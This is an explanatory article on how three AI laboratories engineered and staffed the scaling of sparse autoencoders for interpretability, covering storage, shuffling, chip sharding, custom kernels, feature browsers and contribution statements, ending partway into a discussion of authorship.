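# How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI organised teams to scale sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

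## What is dictionary learning, and why did it need so much engineering?

In AI research, dictionary learning is a way of breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts that a person can understand. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers take trained networks apart to work out how they arrive at their answers. In 2023 the method was still mostly an experiment on very small language models. Over the next two years, interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI turned it into a large engineering programme.

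People often picture that programme as a few research leads choosing the direction and a larger number of engineers carrying it out. Judging whether this is accurate requires some idea of what had to be built, starting with what a language model computes.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token, layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind every model discussed here, each layer reads from a running list for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the token's starting representation and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide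 in a small model and can be tens of thousands wide in a large one.

Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Researchers could interpret a model neuron by neuron if each one responded to a single thing, such as French or legal boilerplate. A few neurons do behave like this, but in language models they seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn very little from seeing that it is active.

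The leading explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a concept that the model is thought to represent as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look faintly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together and interference does little harm.

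Their evidence came from very small networks and synthetic data. They trained a network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it fitted more of them in, at angles to one another. A purely linear version of the network never did this, because it could not filter out the small errors that the overlap causes.

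So superposition can happen, but it may not explain large models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin of informal findings, Tom Henighan compared the superposition hypothesis to caloric theory, the abandoned idea that heat is a substance, which Sadi Carnot still used to analyse engines. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might well be wrong too, but was worth using anyway. In July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) described a related effect in a model's weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They considered it a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general rather than one example at a time.

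Anthropic's researchers tried to train models whose neurons each responded to only one concept. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help predict four equally likely next tokens, A, B, C and D. If it fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Firing for both gives a lower loss, so training favours it. That left the option of training the model as usual and untangling its activations afterwards.

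### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning tries to undo the overlap. It looks for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. A list of activations generally doesn't determine a longer list of feature strengths, because too many longer lists would fit. Assuming that nearly all the strengths are zero makes the problem solvable, but the exact version is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

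Mathematicians have good approximate methods for dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues tried several before settling on a cruder one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They chose it because it can train on billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a language model trained on a large and varied body of text. They also worried that a more sophisticated method might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

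An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one direction in the dictionary. Each learned unit, with its row in E and its column in D, is called a latent. Anthropic's papers also call these units features, but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two terms because a latent the SAE has learned may not match a feature of the model.

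Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty that increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent. The number λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the error. If λ is too low, hundreds of latents are active on every token and the result is no easier to read than the neurons were. If λ is too high, the SAE leaves out much of what the model had computed.

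This original form is called the L1 variant, after the mathematical name for a sum of absolute values. Its known fault is that the penalty depends on how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are, so it pushes all of them towards zero, including those that should be strongly active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers set the level of sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU variant gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting the latent to zero below that threshold and leaving it unchanged above. It also penalises the number of active latents. Unlike TopK, it allows a complicated token to have more active latents than a simple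 one.

Training an SAE does not change the language model. A researcher runs the trained model over a large body of text, records the activations at one chosen point in the model for every token, shuffles the records and trains the SAE on them. The resulting directions have no labels, so a person or another model still has to look at the passages where each latent is active and work out what it responds to.

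### The October 2023 result

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied roughly the simplest language model that has the problem, a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

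One latent in the SAE responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron resembles it. When the researchers switched the latent off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, which shows that the model was using that direction and the SAE had not merely picked up a pattern in the data. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, produced a close match.

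They had picked that example because it was easy to test, so the broader comparison matters more. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random sample for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even form a guess. This is weak evidence, because the only rater was an author and the sample held only 162 latents and neurons. An automated test also favoured latents, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude read a written explanation of each latent and had to identify which tokens the latent made more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

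To measure how much of the layer the SAE explained, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents. They advised treating such figures with great caution, because they expected each further gain to need more and more latents.

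Others had tried the method first. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. Cunningham and colleagues had meanwhile found readable latents in a six-layer model, which was the best evidence at the time that the one-layer result was not a fluke.

Still, commercial models had far more than six layers, and there were specific reasons to doubt that the method would work on them. In a one-layer model, each latent acts almost directly on the output, so its effect is easy to check. In a deep model, many more layers can separate the latent from the output, which makes its effect harder to check. Researchers also had no reliable measure of success. A low loss did not guarantee readable latents, hand scoring was slow, and the obvious automated check was very expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that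 simulating 100,000 latents over one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at the prices of the time.

Researchers also didn't know how many latents a production model would need. Latents split as the dictionary grew. One latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became three in a larger dictionary and many more in the next size up. Even with 256 latents for every neuron, the researchers kept finding new and rarer ones, and concluded that they had not found everything in a model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) later recalled a major concern that the method might not feasibly scale to state-of-the-art models. The open question, they wrote, was whether practical engineering or some deeper difference in how large models operate would get in the way. The only way to find out was to try the method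 on a large model, which would be expensive.

### What size does to a simple method

The three lines of mathematics above describe the whole SAE. The difficulty comes from how many numbers pass through them. Gemma 2 9B, for example, is an openly released Google model with about 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide.

Take storage first. Training an SAE on 8 billion tokens means having 8 billion activation vectors to hand, and at 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes:

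8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 TiB

Lieberum and colleagues put the volume of the activations at about 100 TiB (a tebibyte, TiB, is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The tokens themselves, stored as four-byte numbers, would take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Turning them into activations multiplies the volume by the width of the model.

That figure covers only one site. Google DeepMind wanted SAEs at three sites in each of the model's 42 layers, and in each of the 26 layers of a smaller model in the same family, which brings the total to about 17 pebibytes (some 17,000 TiB). Without stored activations, the language model has to be run again each time someone trains an SAE. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

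The second sum concerns the SAE. Its encoder needs one weight for every pairing of an input number with a latent, and its decoder needs the same again, so the parameter count is roughly twice the input width times the number of latents. For a dictionary of a million latents (strictly 2²⁰, or 1,048,576):

2 × 3,584 × 1,048,576 ≈ 7.5 billion parameters

The SAE for one site in the model is nearly as large as the model itself. By the same formula, the 4,096-latent dictionary of 2023 had about 4 million parameters, so this one is roughly 1,800 times as large. At 32-bit precision its weights take 30 gigabytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two more numbers for each weight, which brings the total to 90 gigabytes before any data are loaded. At that size, engineers have to consider splitting the SAE across several chips.

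Bricken and colleagues had anticipated this. Near the end of their paper, they imagined an SAE with a hundred latents for each dimension of a 10,000-wide layer, which comes to 20 billion parameters. Since many features would be rare, they added, the SAE might have to see a substantial fraction of the model's training text, and could cost more than the model. They were encouraged that much of the remaining problem was now engineering and scaling, which the large AI laboratories had plenty of practice at.

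Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream rather than the neurons, partly because the stream is smaller. There are four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so training on the stream cuts both the storage and the parameters for a given number of latents to about a quarter.

Training compute grows faster than the size of the dictionary. For a fixed input width, compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and bigger dictionaries need more steps. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving rises roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times the data and a little over three times the compute. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so dictionaries have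 to grow as models do.

Scaling up took more than extra disks and chips, because the 2023 recipe stopped working well. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that at large dictionary sizes it frequently gave a higher loss, many near-identical latents, or many dead ones, which had stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. A dead latent occupies as much memory as a live one, so a dictionary of 16 million latents with 90% dead has only 1.6 million working latents but takes up the memory of all 16 million. Fixing this took research into the training method, while the volume of data called for systems to shuffle, split and display it. The two kinds of work depended on each other, because an idea that helped at 4,096 latents might do harm at 4 million, and researchers needed systems that could run at 4 million to find out.

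All three laboratories published large SAE runs within a few months. Anthropic reported SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, on 21 May 2024. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. On 31 July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a freely available set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

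## What did the engineers build?

The three laboratories needed different systems because they had chosen different targets. Anthropic trained three SAEs at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents. OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents at a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Google DeepMind aimed to cover every layer of two openly released models, and trained hundreds of SAEs, most with between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. OpenAI's largest SAE was far too big for one chip, so its engineers had to split a single training run into hundreds of pieces. Most of DeepMind's SAEs fitted on eight chips each, and the difficulty was supplying data to so many runs.

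DeepMind also published the fullest account of the resources its programme used. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if each sparsity level is counted separately. Lieberum and colleagues reported storing about 20 pebibytes of activations and using more than 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They cautioned that many of the latents probably overlap, so the latent count is a better measure of effort than of how many concepts they found.

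### Getting activations out of a model

A language model's code takes in tokens, returns predictions and discards the activations, which are the numbers it computes in between. Researchers who want the activations have to change the code or interrupt it. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals, and called good tools for saving and altering activations essential. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes the tools in some detail.

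Other people maintained the model code and kept changing it, so a copy made by the interpretability team would have gone out of date. Instead, the team kept a list of replacements, each of which swaps one expression in the code for another when the program runs. For example, a line that adds an MLP's output to the residual stream becomes one that also records the output. The tool that makes the replacements matches the parsed structure of the code, so a change in spacing or a new comment doesn't break it. The model's maintainers don't have to do anything, but the interpretability team has to test the replacements constantly, because any edit to the model might change what the replacements do.

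The team also wanted to alter activations during a calculation, so it used greenlets, a Python tool that lets one piece of running code hand control to another and resume later. At each marked point, the model's calculation pauses and passes the current value to the researcher's code, which can inspect the value or replace it before the calculation resumes.

Memory caused more trouble. DeepMind works in JAX, a machine learning library that compiles a program before running it. A model's layers are nearly identical, so programmers write them as a loop, which compiles quickly. But the obvious way of collecting activations from a loop kept the values from every layer, even when the researcher wanted only one, and could use up the chip's memory. Writing out every layer separately solved the memory problem but made compilation slow. The engineers instead carried a reserved slot through the loop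 and filled it only at the layer they wanted. In preliminary tests on models with about 12 billion parameters, this compiled several times faster and ran about as efficiently. All this work was fairly original, although most of it solved problems that came from DeepMind's own software and had little to do with SAEs in particular.

### Storing activations or generating them again

DeepMind stored the activations it read from the model, because disk space was much cheaper than running the model again. The saving depends on how often the team reuses the same data. Gemma Scope covers 204 sites in its two smaller models, so 2,000 SAEs is roughly ten per site, usually two dictionary sizes at about five levels of sparsity each. Without stored activations, DeepMind would have had to run the language model over the text about ten times, and again whenever somebody wanted to retrain an SAE.

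A team that knew all its settings in advance could avoid the repetition by running the model once and training all ten SAEs side by side as the activations came out. Lieberum and colleagues accepted that generating activations on the fly would be better in that case, and also when disk space is short or disks are slow. But they were still experimenting, and wanted to be able to change only the sparsity and retrain whenever they liked.

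In *Llama Scope*, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each token's activation vector at one site takes up 8 kilobytes, and the group kept the vectors only in a temporary buffer. The language model fills the buffer with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. When the SAE has used half of them, training pauses while the language model refills the buffer and the program shuffles the contents again.

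When training uses several GPUs, each holds a full copy of the language model and its own buffer, while the SAE is split across them. He and colleagues chose this arrangement because generating activations is slow but takes relatively little memory, whereas an SAE trains quickly but takes a lot. A single Nvidia A100 was enough to train an SAE on the 8-billion-parameter model. They estimated that storing the activations before training would have taken about 2 terabytes of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 megabytes a second. At 8 kilobytes a token, 2 terabytes holds only about 250 million tokens, so a run as long as DeepMind's, at 4 to 16 billion tokens, would need much more disk space.

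Every new SAE at a site required generating that site's activations again. This was tolerable for Llama Scope, which trained only two SAEs at each of 128 sites. DeepMind trained about ten at each site, with more to come, so the same choice would have meant repeating much more work.

Researchers have since looked for ways to store less. The simplest is to use fewer bits per number. He et al. used 16 bits throughout, half of what DeepMind used, citing a DeepMind comparison in which 16 and 32 bits gave similar results. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) tested more severe compression on GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. Yeung retrained the same SAE on compressed copies of the same activations and counted how many of the original SAE's more active latents had a close match in the retrained one.

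Rounding to 16 bits kept 61% of them, compared with 23% when Yeung changed only the random seed. Cutting each number to 4 bits in the simplest way kept 16%, fewer than with a new seed, because a few positions in each vector hold much larger values than the rest. A single scale for the whole vector has to cover those values, which leaves few of the 16 available levels for the other positions. Rescaling each position separately before rounding raised the figure to 38% with no increase in raw file size. On DeepMind's scale, storing 4 bits per number would reduce 20 pebibytes to about 2.5. But Yeung's basic runs used 33 million tokens, counting repeats, and nobody has shown that the result holds for billions.

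The other way to save space is to reuse activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total length of training and varied the number of distinct activations. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 16,000 latents did about as well on 20 to 40 million activations, replayed many times, as on fresh ones throughout. This cuts storage by a factor of 32 to 64. Gao and colleagues had already reused activations in some comparison runs on GPT-2, training for eight passes over their data, while Anthropic used each activation once.

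Replay helped less with larger dictionaries. At 128,000 latents, the stored set had to contain 160 to 320 million activations, only 4 to 8 times fewer than without replay, and this requirement roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size. If that pattern continued, a dictionary of a million latents would need 1.3 to 2.6 billion different activations, compared with the 16 billion tokens that DeepMind used. A dictionary of 16 million latents would need 20 to 41 billion. OpenAI trained its dictionary of that size on 40 billion tokens, so replay might have reduced the number of activations it needed by almost nothing. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the sizes that Koriagin and colleagues tested, and they could easily be wrong.

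There is also a reason to expect trouble with rare features. If a feature appears with probability p on each token, and tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from a store of U activations is:

(1 − p)^U

A store of 40 million activations has about a 67% chance of missing a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens, and if the feature is missing, replaying the store can't add it. In 1.28 billion fresh activations, the feature would appear about 13 times. Koriagin and colleagues chose the size of their store by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and one feature that rare would hardly affect it. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has no room for such features anyway, but capturing them is a large part of the reason for a laboratory to build a dictionary of 34 million.

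Storage is still a problem for newer methods. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training a relative of the SAE, compresses its stored activations by up to 3.6 times.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

A language model produces activations in the order of the text, so neighbouring vectors tend to be similar. An SAE trained on them in that order could learn patterns that come only from the order. Anthropic's early datasets fitted on one GPU, where they were trivial to shuffle. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes what happened when the datasets outgrew one GPU.

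The engineers shuffled the data with a system that was quicker to write than one that could handle any amount of data. They generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among K jobs. Each job read all the data, picked out the records that belonged in its share, and wrote them in their new order. This worked, but reading the whole dataset took each job hours at first and later days. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had 100 terabytes of training data, or 100 billion records of one kilobyte each. In its post, Anthropic called shuffling at this stage "a major headache".

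Suppose each job has 100 gigabytes of memory to work in. A job can then produce at most a thousandth of the 100 terabytes, so the old method needs 1,000 jobs, and each of them reads the full dataset:

1,000 jobs × 100 TB = 100,000 TB, or 100 petabytes

For the replacement, the engineers took a method from a blog post about shuffling large datasets and extended it to work in several passes. In the first pass, 1,000 jobs each read a different 100 gigabytes, shuffle it in memory and split it into 100 numbered files of 1 gigabyte. The files numbered 1 together hold the first hundredth of the final order, the files numbered 2 hold the next hundredth, and so on, making 100 groups of 1 terabyte each. Each record is now in the right group, but the records within a group are not yet in their final order.

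A pile of 1 terabyte doesn't fit in memory either, so on the second pass ten jobs deal each pile out again, into 100 smaller piles of 10 gigabytes. Those do fit. On the third pass a job loads each small pile, shuffles it and writes it out in its final order. Every pass reads the dataset once:

3 passes × 100 TB = 300 TB

The new method reads about 1/330 as much data as the old one. It writes 300 terabytes instead of 100, but the extra 200 terabytes are small compared with the 100 petabytes of reading it saves. Each additional pass multiplies the amount of data it can shuffle by 100.

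Anthropic's engineers described distributed shuffling as neither novel nor cutting-edge, and expected that better and faster versions than theirs existed. They wanted to stop thinking about shuffling, and after the change they did.

DeepMind may have avoided most of the problem by accepting a less thorough shuffle. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million. For Gemma 2 9B, such a bucket takes up about 14 gigabytes, which one machine can hold in memory, so no data has to move between machines. If the passages are about 1,000 tokens long, a bucket mixes around 1,000 of them, and a training batch of 4,096 activations contains only about four from each. Llama Scope's buffer, which is reshuffled at every refill, works on the same principle.

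Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve results much, but they hadn't tested this systematically and invited others to do so. If they were right, Anthropic solved a harder problem than it needed to. Anthropic's engineers had little reason to check, because the full shuffle had become fast.

### Keeping the chips supplied

An SAE has only two layers, so each step of training is over very quickly, and the next batch of activations has to be ready. Lieberum and colleagues gave an example in which eight of Google's TPU chips processed one batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds. If the activations come from Gemma 2 9B, one batch takes up about 59 megabytes:

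4,096 activations × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 59 million bytes

Training one SAE meant reading about 60 megabytes of activations every 45 milliseconds, or about 1.3 gigabytes a second. A language model training on the same tokens would need only 16 kilobytes per step. DeepMind was training several SAEs at each site.

The engineers put shared servers between the disks and the training runs. Each site had several servers, each handling one continuous slice of that site's data. A server read batches from disk into a buffer and sent them to every run that requested them, so ten SAEs at one site could train on a single stream of disk reads. As the runs progressed, the server replaced the oldest batches with new ones.

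The runs train at different speeds because wide dictionaries take longer and jobs sometimes crash or lose their chips to other users. Each run keeps a record of the batches it has used, and if one falls behind, the servers go through the dataset again and supply what it missed. As a result, two SAEs at the same site may train on somewhat different data in a different order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less controlled. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency easily outweighed this drawback.

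They also rescaled the activations at each site by a constant, chosen so that their average squared length was one. Raw lengths vary between sites by several orders of magnitude. Without the rescaling, a sparsity setting that worked at one layer might fail at another, and the team would have had to search for good settings at each of the 204 sites. After training, they adjusted the SAEs' weights so that users can feed in activations without rescaling them.

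### Splitting one SAE across many chips

Two common ways to divide a training run across chips are data parallelism and tensor sharding. In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the SAE and works on a different part of the batch. The chips must then combine their gradients, the numbers the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. In tensor sharding, each chip holds a different slice of the dictionary and works on the whole batch. Each chip produces a partial reconstruction from its own latents, and the chips add these together.

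Tensor sharding suits SAEs particularly well because the chips have so little to exchange. There is one gradient for every weight, which makes about 2 × width × latents. A reconstruction has only as many numbers as the activation vector, which makes batch size × width for the whole batch. Dividing one by the other gives a rough comparison:

(2 × width × latents) ÷ (batch size × width) = 2 × latents ÷ batch size

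DeepMind used data parallelism for its smallest dictionaries and tensor sharding for all the others. With a batch of 4,096, data parallelism has to combine 64 times as many numbers as tensor sharding for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, but only 8 times as many for one of 16,384. The smallest dictionaries also train so fast that copying each batch from the host computer to the chips takes longer than the training step. Data parallelism reduces this copying because each chip needs only its own part of the batch.

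Templeton and colleagues also used tensor sharding for their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues took it furthest, splitting OpenAI's SAE of 16 million latents 512 ways, so that each piece held about 32,000 latents. Two other standard techniques, pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism, were no use to them because both depend on a model having many layers that different chips can work on or load in turn.

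Each piece has only the strengths of its own latents, so the pieces have to exchange candidates before the TopK rule can determine which latents stay active. To keep the exchange small, Gao and colleagues limited each piece to about twice its even share of the candidates. In principle, this could drop a latent that belongs in the top k if too many of the strongest are in the same piece.

They also used unusually large batches of 131,072 tokens, whereas earlier work on SAEs had used 2,048 or 4,096. A larger batch gives each chip more to do between exchanges. In tests on GPT-2 small, the final loss hardly depended on batch size if the researchers tuned the other settings and trained until the SAE stopped improving. Batch size mattered substantially for runs that stopped earlier, at a fixed compute budget.

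### Skipping the zeros

The most specialised code in these projects took advantage of sparsity. An SAE with 16 million latents might have 32 of them active on a given token, but the standard calculation still multiplies all 16 million strengths by their directions, and nearly all of the results are zero.

Gao and colleagues wrote their own kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, to skip calculations involving zeros. One multiplies an ordinary matrix by one that is mostly zeros. Another multiplies two ordinary matrices but calculates only the entries that the SAE needs. A plain training step contains about six large multiplications of similar size, two to run the SAE forwards and four to calculate how its weights and offsets should change. The encoder's forward step has to stay complete, because finding the strongest latents requires calculating all of them. The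 kernels avoid the other five multiplications or reduce them to very little compute, so Gao and colleagues gave a sixfold saving in compute as the theoretical limit.

They reported that at the largest sizes a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs, and that their biggest runs would not have been feasible without the systems work. The estimate is their own, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The savings also helped with dead latents. Their fix adds a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. Because the encoder has already run by then, the second loss adds only about 10% to the compute.

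In the biggest runs, the GPT-4 SAEs became unstable at higher learning rates unless Gao and colleagues capped the size of the gradients. Very occasionally the second loss came out as an invalid number, which would have ruined the run, so the code set it to zero whenever that happened. The kernels were new code, but the laboratories' engineers could take tensor sharding almost unchanged from the training of large language models.

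### Showing people millions of latents

Before anyone could label millions of latents, the engineers had to find suitable passages for each one. Anthropic searched a dataset of 100 million tokens for those that activate each latent most strongly, and also for a random selection of the others, because the strongest examples alone can mislead. Gao and colleagues mention a unit from earlier OpenAI work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responded to "stop" in general scored well, although it was much too broad.

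At first a single job did all of Anthropic's searching. The later system, as Anthropic described it in June 2024, works as follows.

1. Many jobs each take one slice of the dataset and one slice of the latents. For each latent, a job keeps the K tokens with the strongest activation and ten times as many random ones. The transformer's activations are already in storage, so the language model doesn't have to run again.
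2. Another set of jobs, divided by latent, merges these lists. Each latent now has its strongest examples from the whole dataset, along with a random set.
3. The jobs go back through the dataset, slice by slice. They copy out the activations around each chosen example and write them into a separate file for each group of latents.
4. A last set of jobs, one for each group, reads its own file, calculates how strongly the latent responds to the words around each example, and saves the results in a form that a web page can display.

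The third step was added later. Without it, the jobs in the last step had to fetch their examples from all over the dataset, with no easy way to read only the parts they needed. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples in their paper from each latent's top 20. If K were 20, 34 million latents would have up to 680 million examples between them. Many latents are dead or too rare to fill their lists, so the real total would be lower, but there would still be far too many examples to look up one at a time. The third step copies the data into files by destination so that each file can be read straight through, the same method that fixed the shuffle.

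The examples that Templeton and colleagues displayed in the browser came from two public text collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and not from Anthropic's internal training data. Neither collection includes the conversations Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude. If a latent matters mainly when Claude is talking to a user, its examples in the browser might therefore suggest a different meaning or show very little.

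OpenAI also built a viewer and released it for its GPT-2 SAEs and the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE. Lieberum and colleagues directed readers of Gemma Scope to an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, an outside website.

### Running and checking the experiments

Collecting, shuffling, training and displaying each involve many jobs on a computing cluster, and most of them can't start until others have finished. Anthropic's team built an orchestrator that starts the jobs in the right order. Researchers can also have it run only some of them, for instance to redo the displays without retraining the SAE. A web page shows which jobs are running and their progress. Companies that process a lot of data commonly have such systems, and Templeton and colleagues reported using theirs heavily.

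They also regularly trained a standard set of SAEs without experimental changes, as a baseline for judging changes to the training method. If these SAEs came out worse than the last time, something in the shared code had probably gone wrong. This check is more useful for SAEs than for most software, because a mistake in the training code may not cause an error message. It may just produce a somewhat worse dictionary, and researchers had no agreed measure of how good a dictionary should be.

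The remaining tools let researchers work with a finished SAE. Anthropic put its SAEs on a server that other programs could query, and built pages that used the server to show which latents were active on a given prompt or image. Another page let researchers steer the model by setting a latent to a chosen strength, then see how the model's answers changed.

Steering needs more care than it might seem to. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to about a third of it unexplained. If the program passed only the SAE's reconstruction back to the model, it would lose all of that, and the answers might change for reasons that have nothing to do with the latent. Templeton and colleagues therefore split each activation vector x into the reconstruction and the error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back.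 Because the decoder only adds up directions, the effect is simple. If latent i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and the researcher wants strength s, the new vector is:

x′ = x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

The program does this at every token and lets the later layers run as usual. Researchers typically tried strengths between −10 and 10 times the latent's highest value in the training data. Values within the normal range often had no interesting effect. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down and might repeat a single token for ever. Finding a useful value took trial and error, so the team also worked on making the page faster.

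Anthropic built hardly any of this in advance. Many research ideas fail, so the team avoided heavy engineering on each one until it showed some sign of success. When the team began working on SAEs, it didn't know whether they would work, and it put more into infrastructure only as experiments made it more confident. Under this policy, the first shuffle was quick to write and let the research continue, but it later kept the team waiting for days.

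Anthropic explained all this in a post recruiting engineers, so it had a reason to stress how much engineering remained. Its claim that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability therefore deserves some caution. But the shuffle and the display system are concrete examples, and OpenAI and DeepMind were not advertising jobs when they described similar difficulties. Anthropic also wrote that it considered research and engineering inseparable, and that team members often switched between them, scaling the existing system a little further to launch an experiment before returning to research.

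## Who did the work, and who set the direction?

Contribution statements, the parts of papers that record who did what, are better evidence of who set the direction than Anthropic's claim that research and engineering are inseparable. All three laboratories included one in their main SAE paper of 2024. Anthropic's claim implies that the engineers writing the code also chose the experiments, not just a few leads. But Anthropic made the claim while recruiting engineers, and had a reason to promise them a part in the research.

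These statements have weaknesses too, because authors describe their own work and list tasks without saying how long each one took or who approved it. But the statements weren't written to attract applicants, and they name individuals, whose work on other papers is also on record.

### How large was Anthropic's team?

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people. The team had hired ten people during 2023, so if all of them stayed, more than half the team had been there for less than a year and a half. Anthropic roughly estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, so about a third of them would have been at Anthropic. The estimate may leave out students and people who did this research alongside other work.

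Not all 17 worked on SAEs. The team had three main groups, which worked on dictionary learning, attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) and circuits. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn were also starting a smaller working group, shared with the team that trains Anthropic's models, to look for model designs that are easier to interpret.

The team had grown to 18 by the time Templeton and colleagues published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May. It was the same size in mid-June, when Anthropic wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, enough to make the team almost 40% larger. Its members lived in five cities, with the largest group in San Francisco, and came from fields including neuroscience, physics and data visualisation.

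Wanting five engineers and two managers is weaker support for the common picture than it seems. The job description asked for generalists who could build data pipelines, run machine learning experiments and make better use of GPUs, and running experiments is usually part of a researcher's job. Three weeks earlier, Templeton and colleagues had also invited research scientists to apply.

### Anthropic's 26 authors

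In its contribution statement, *Scaling Monosemanticity* credits Tom Henighan with leading the dictionary learning project, Olah with giving high-level research guidance, and Shan Carter with managing the whole interpretability team. Other people coordinated individual sections of the paper.

Below that level, the same people are often credited with more than one kind of work. The table sorts all 26 authors by the contributions Templeton and colleagues list for them. Infrastructure means building or extending software for the research, and experiments include analysing the results. The table leaves out writing, diagrams and a code clean-up that much of the team joined.

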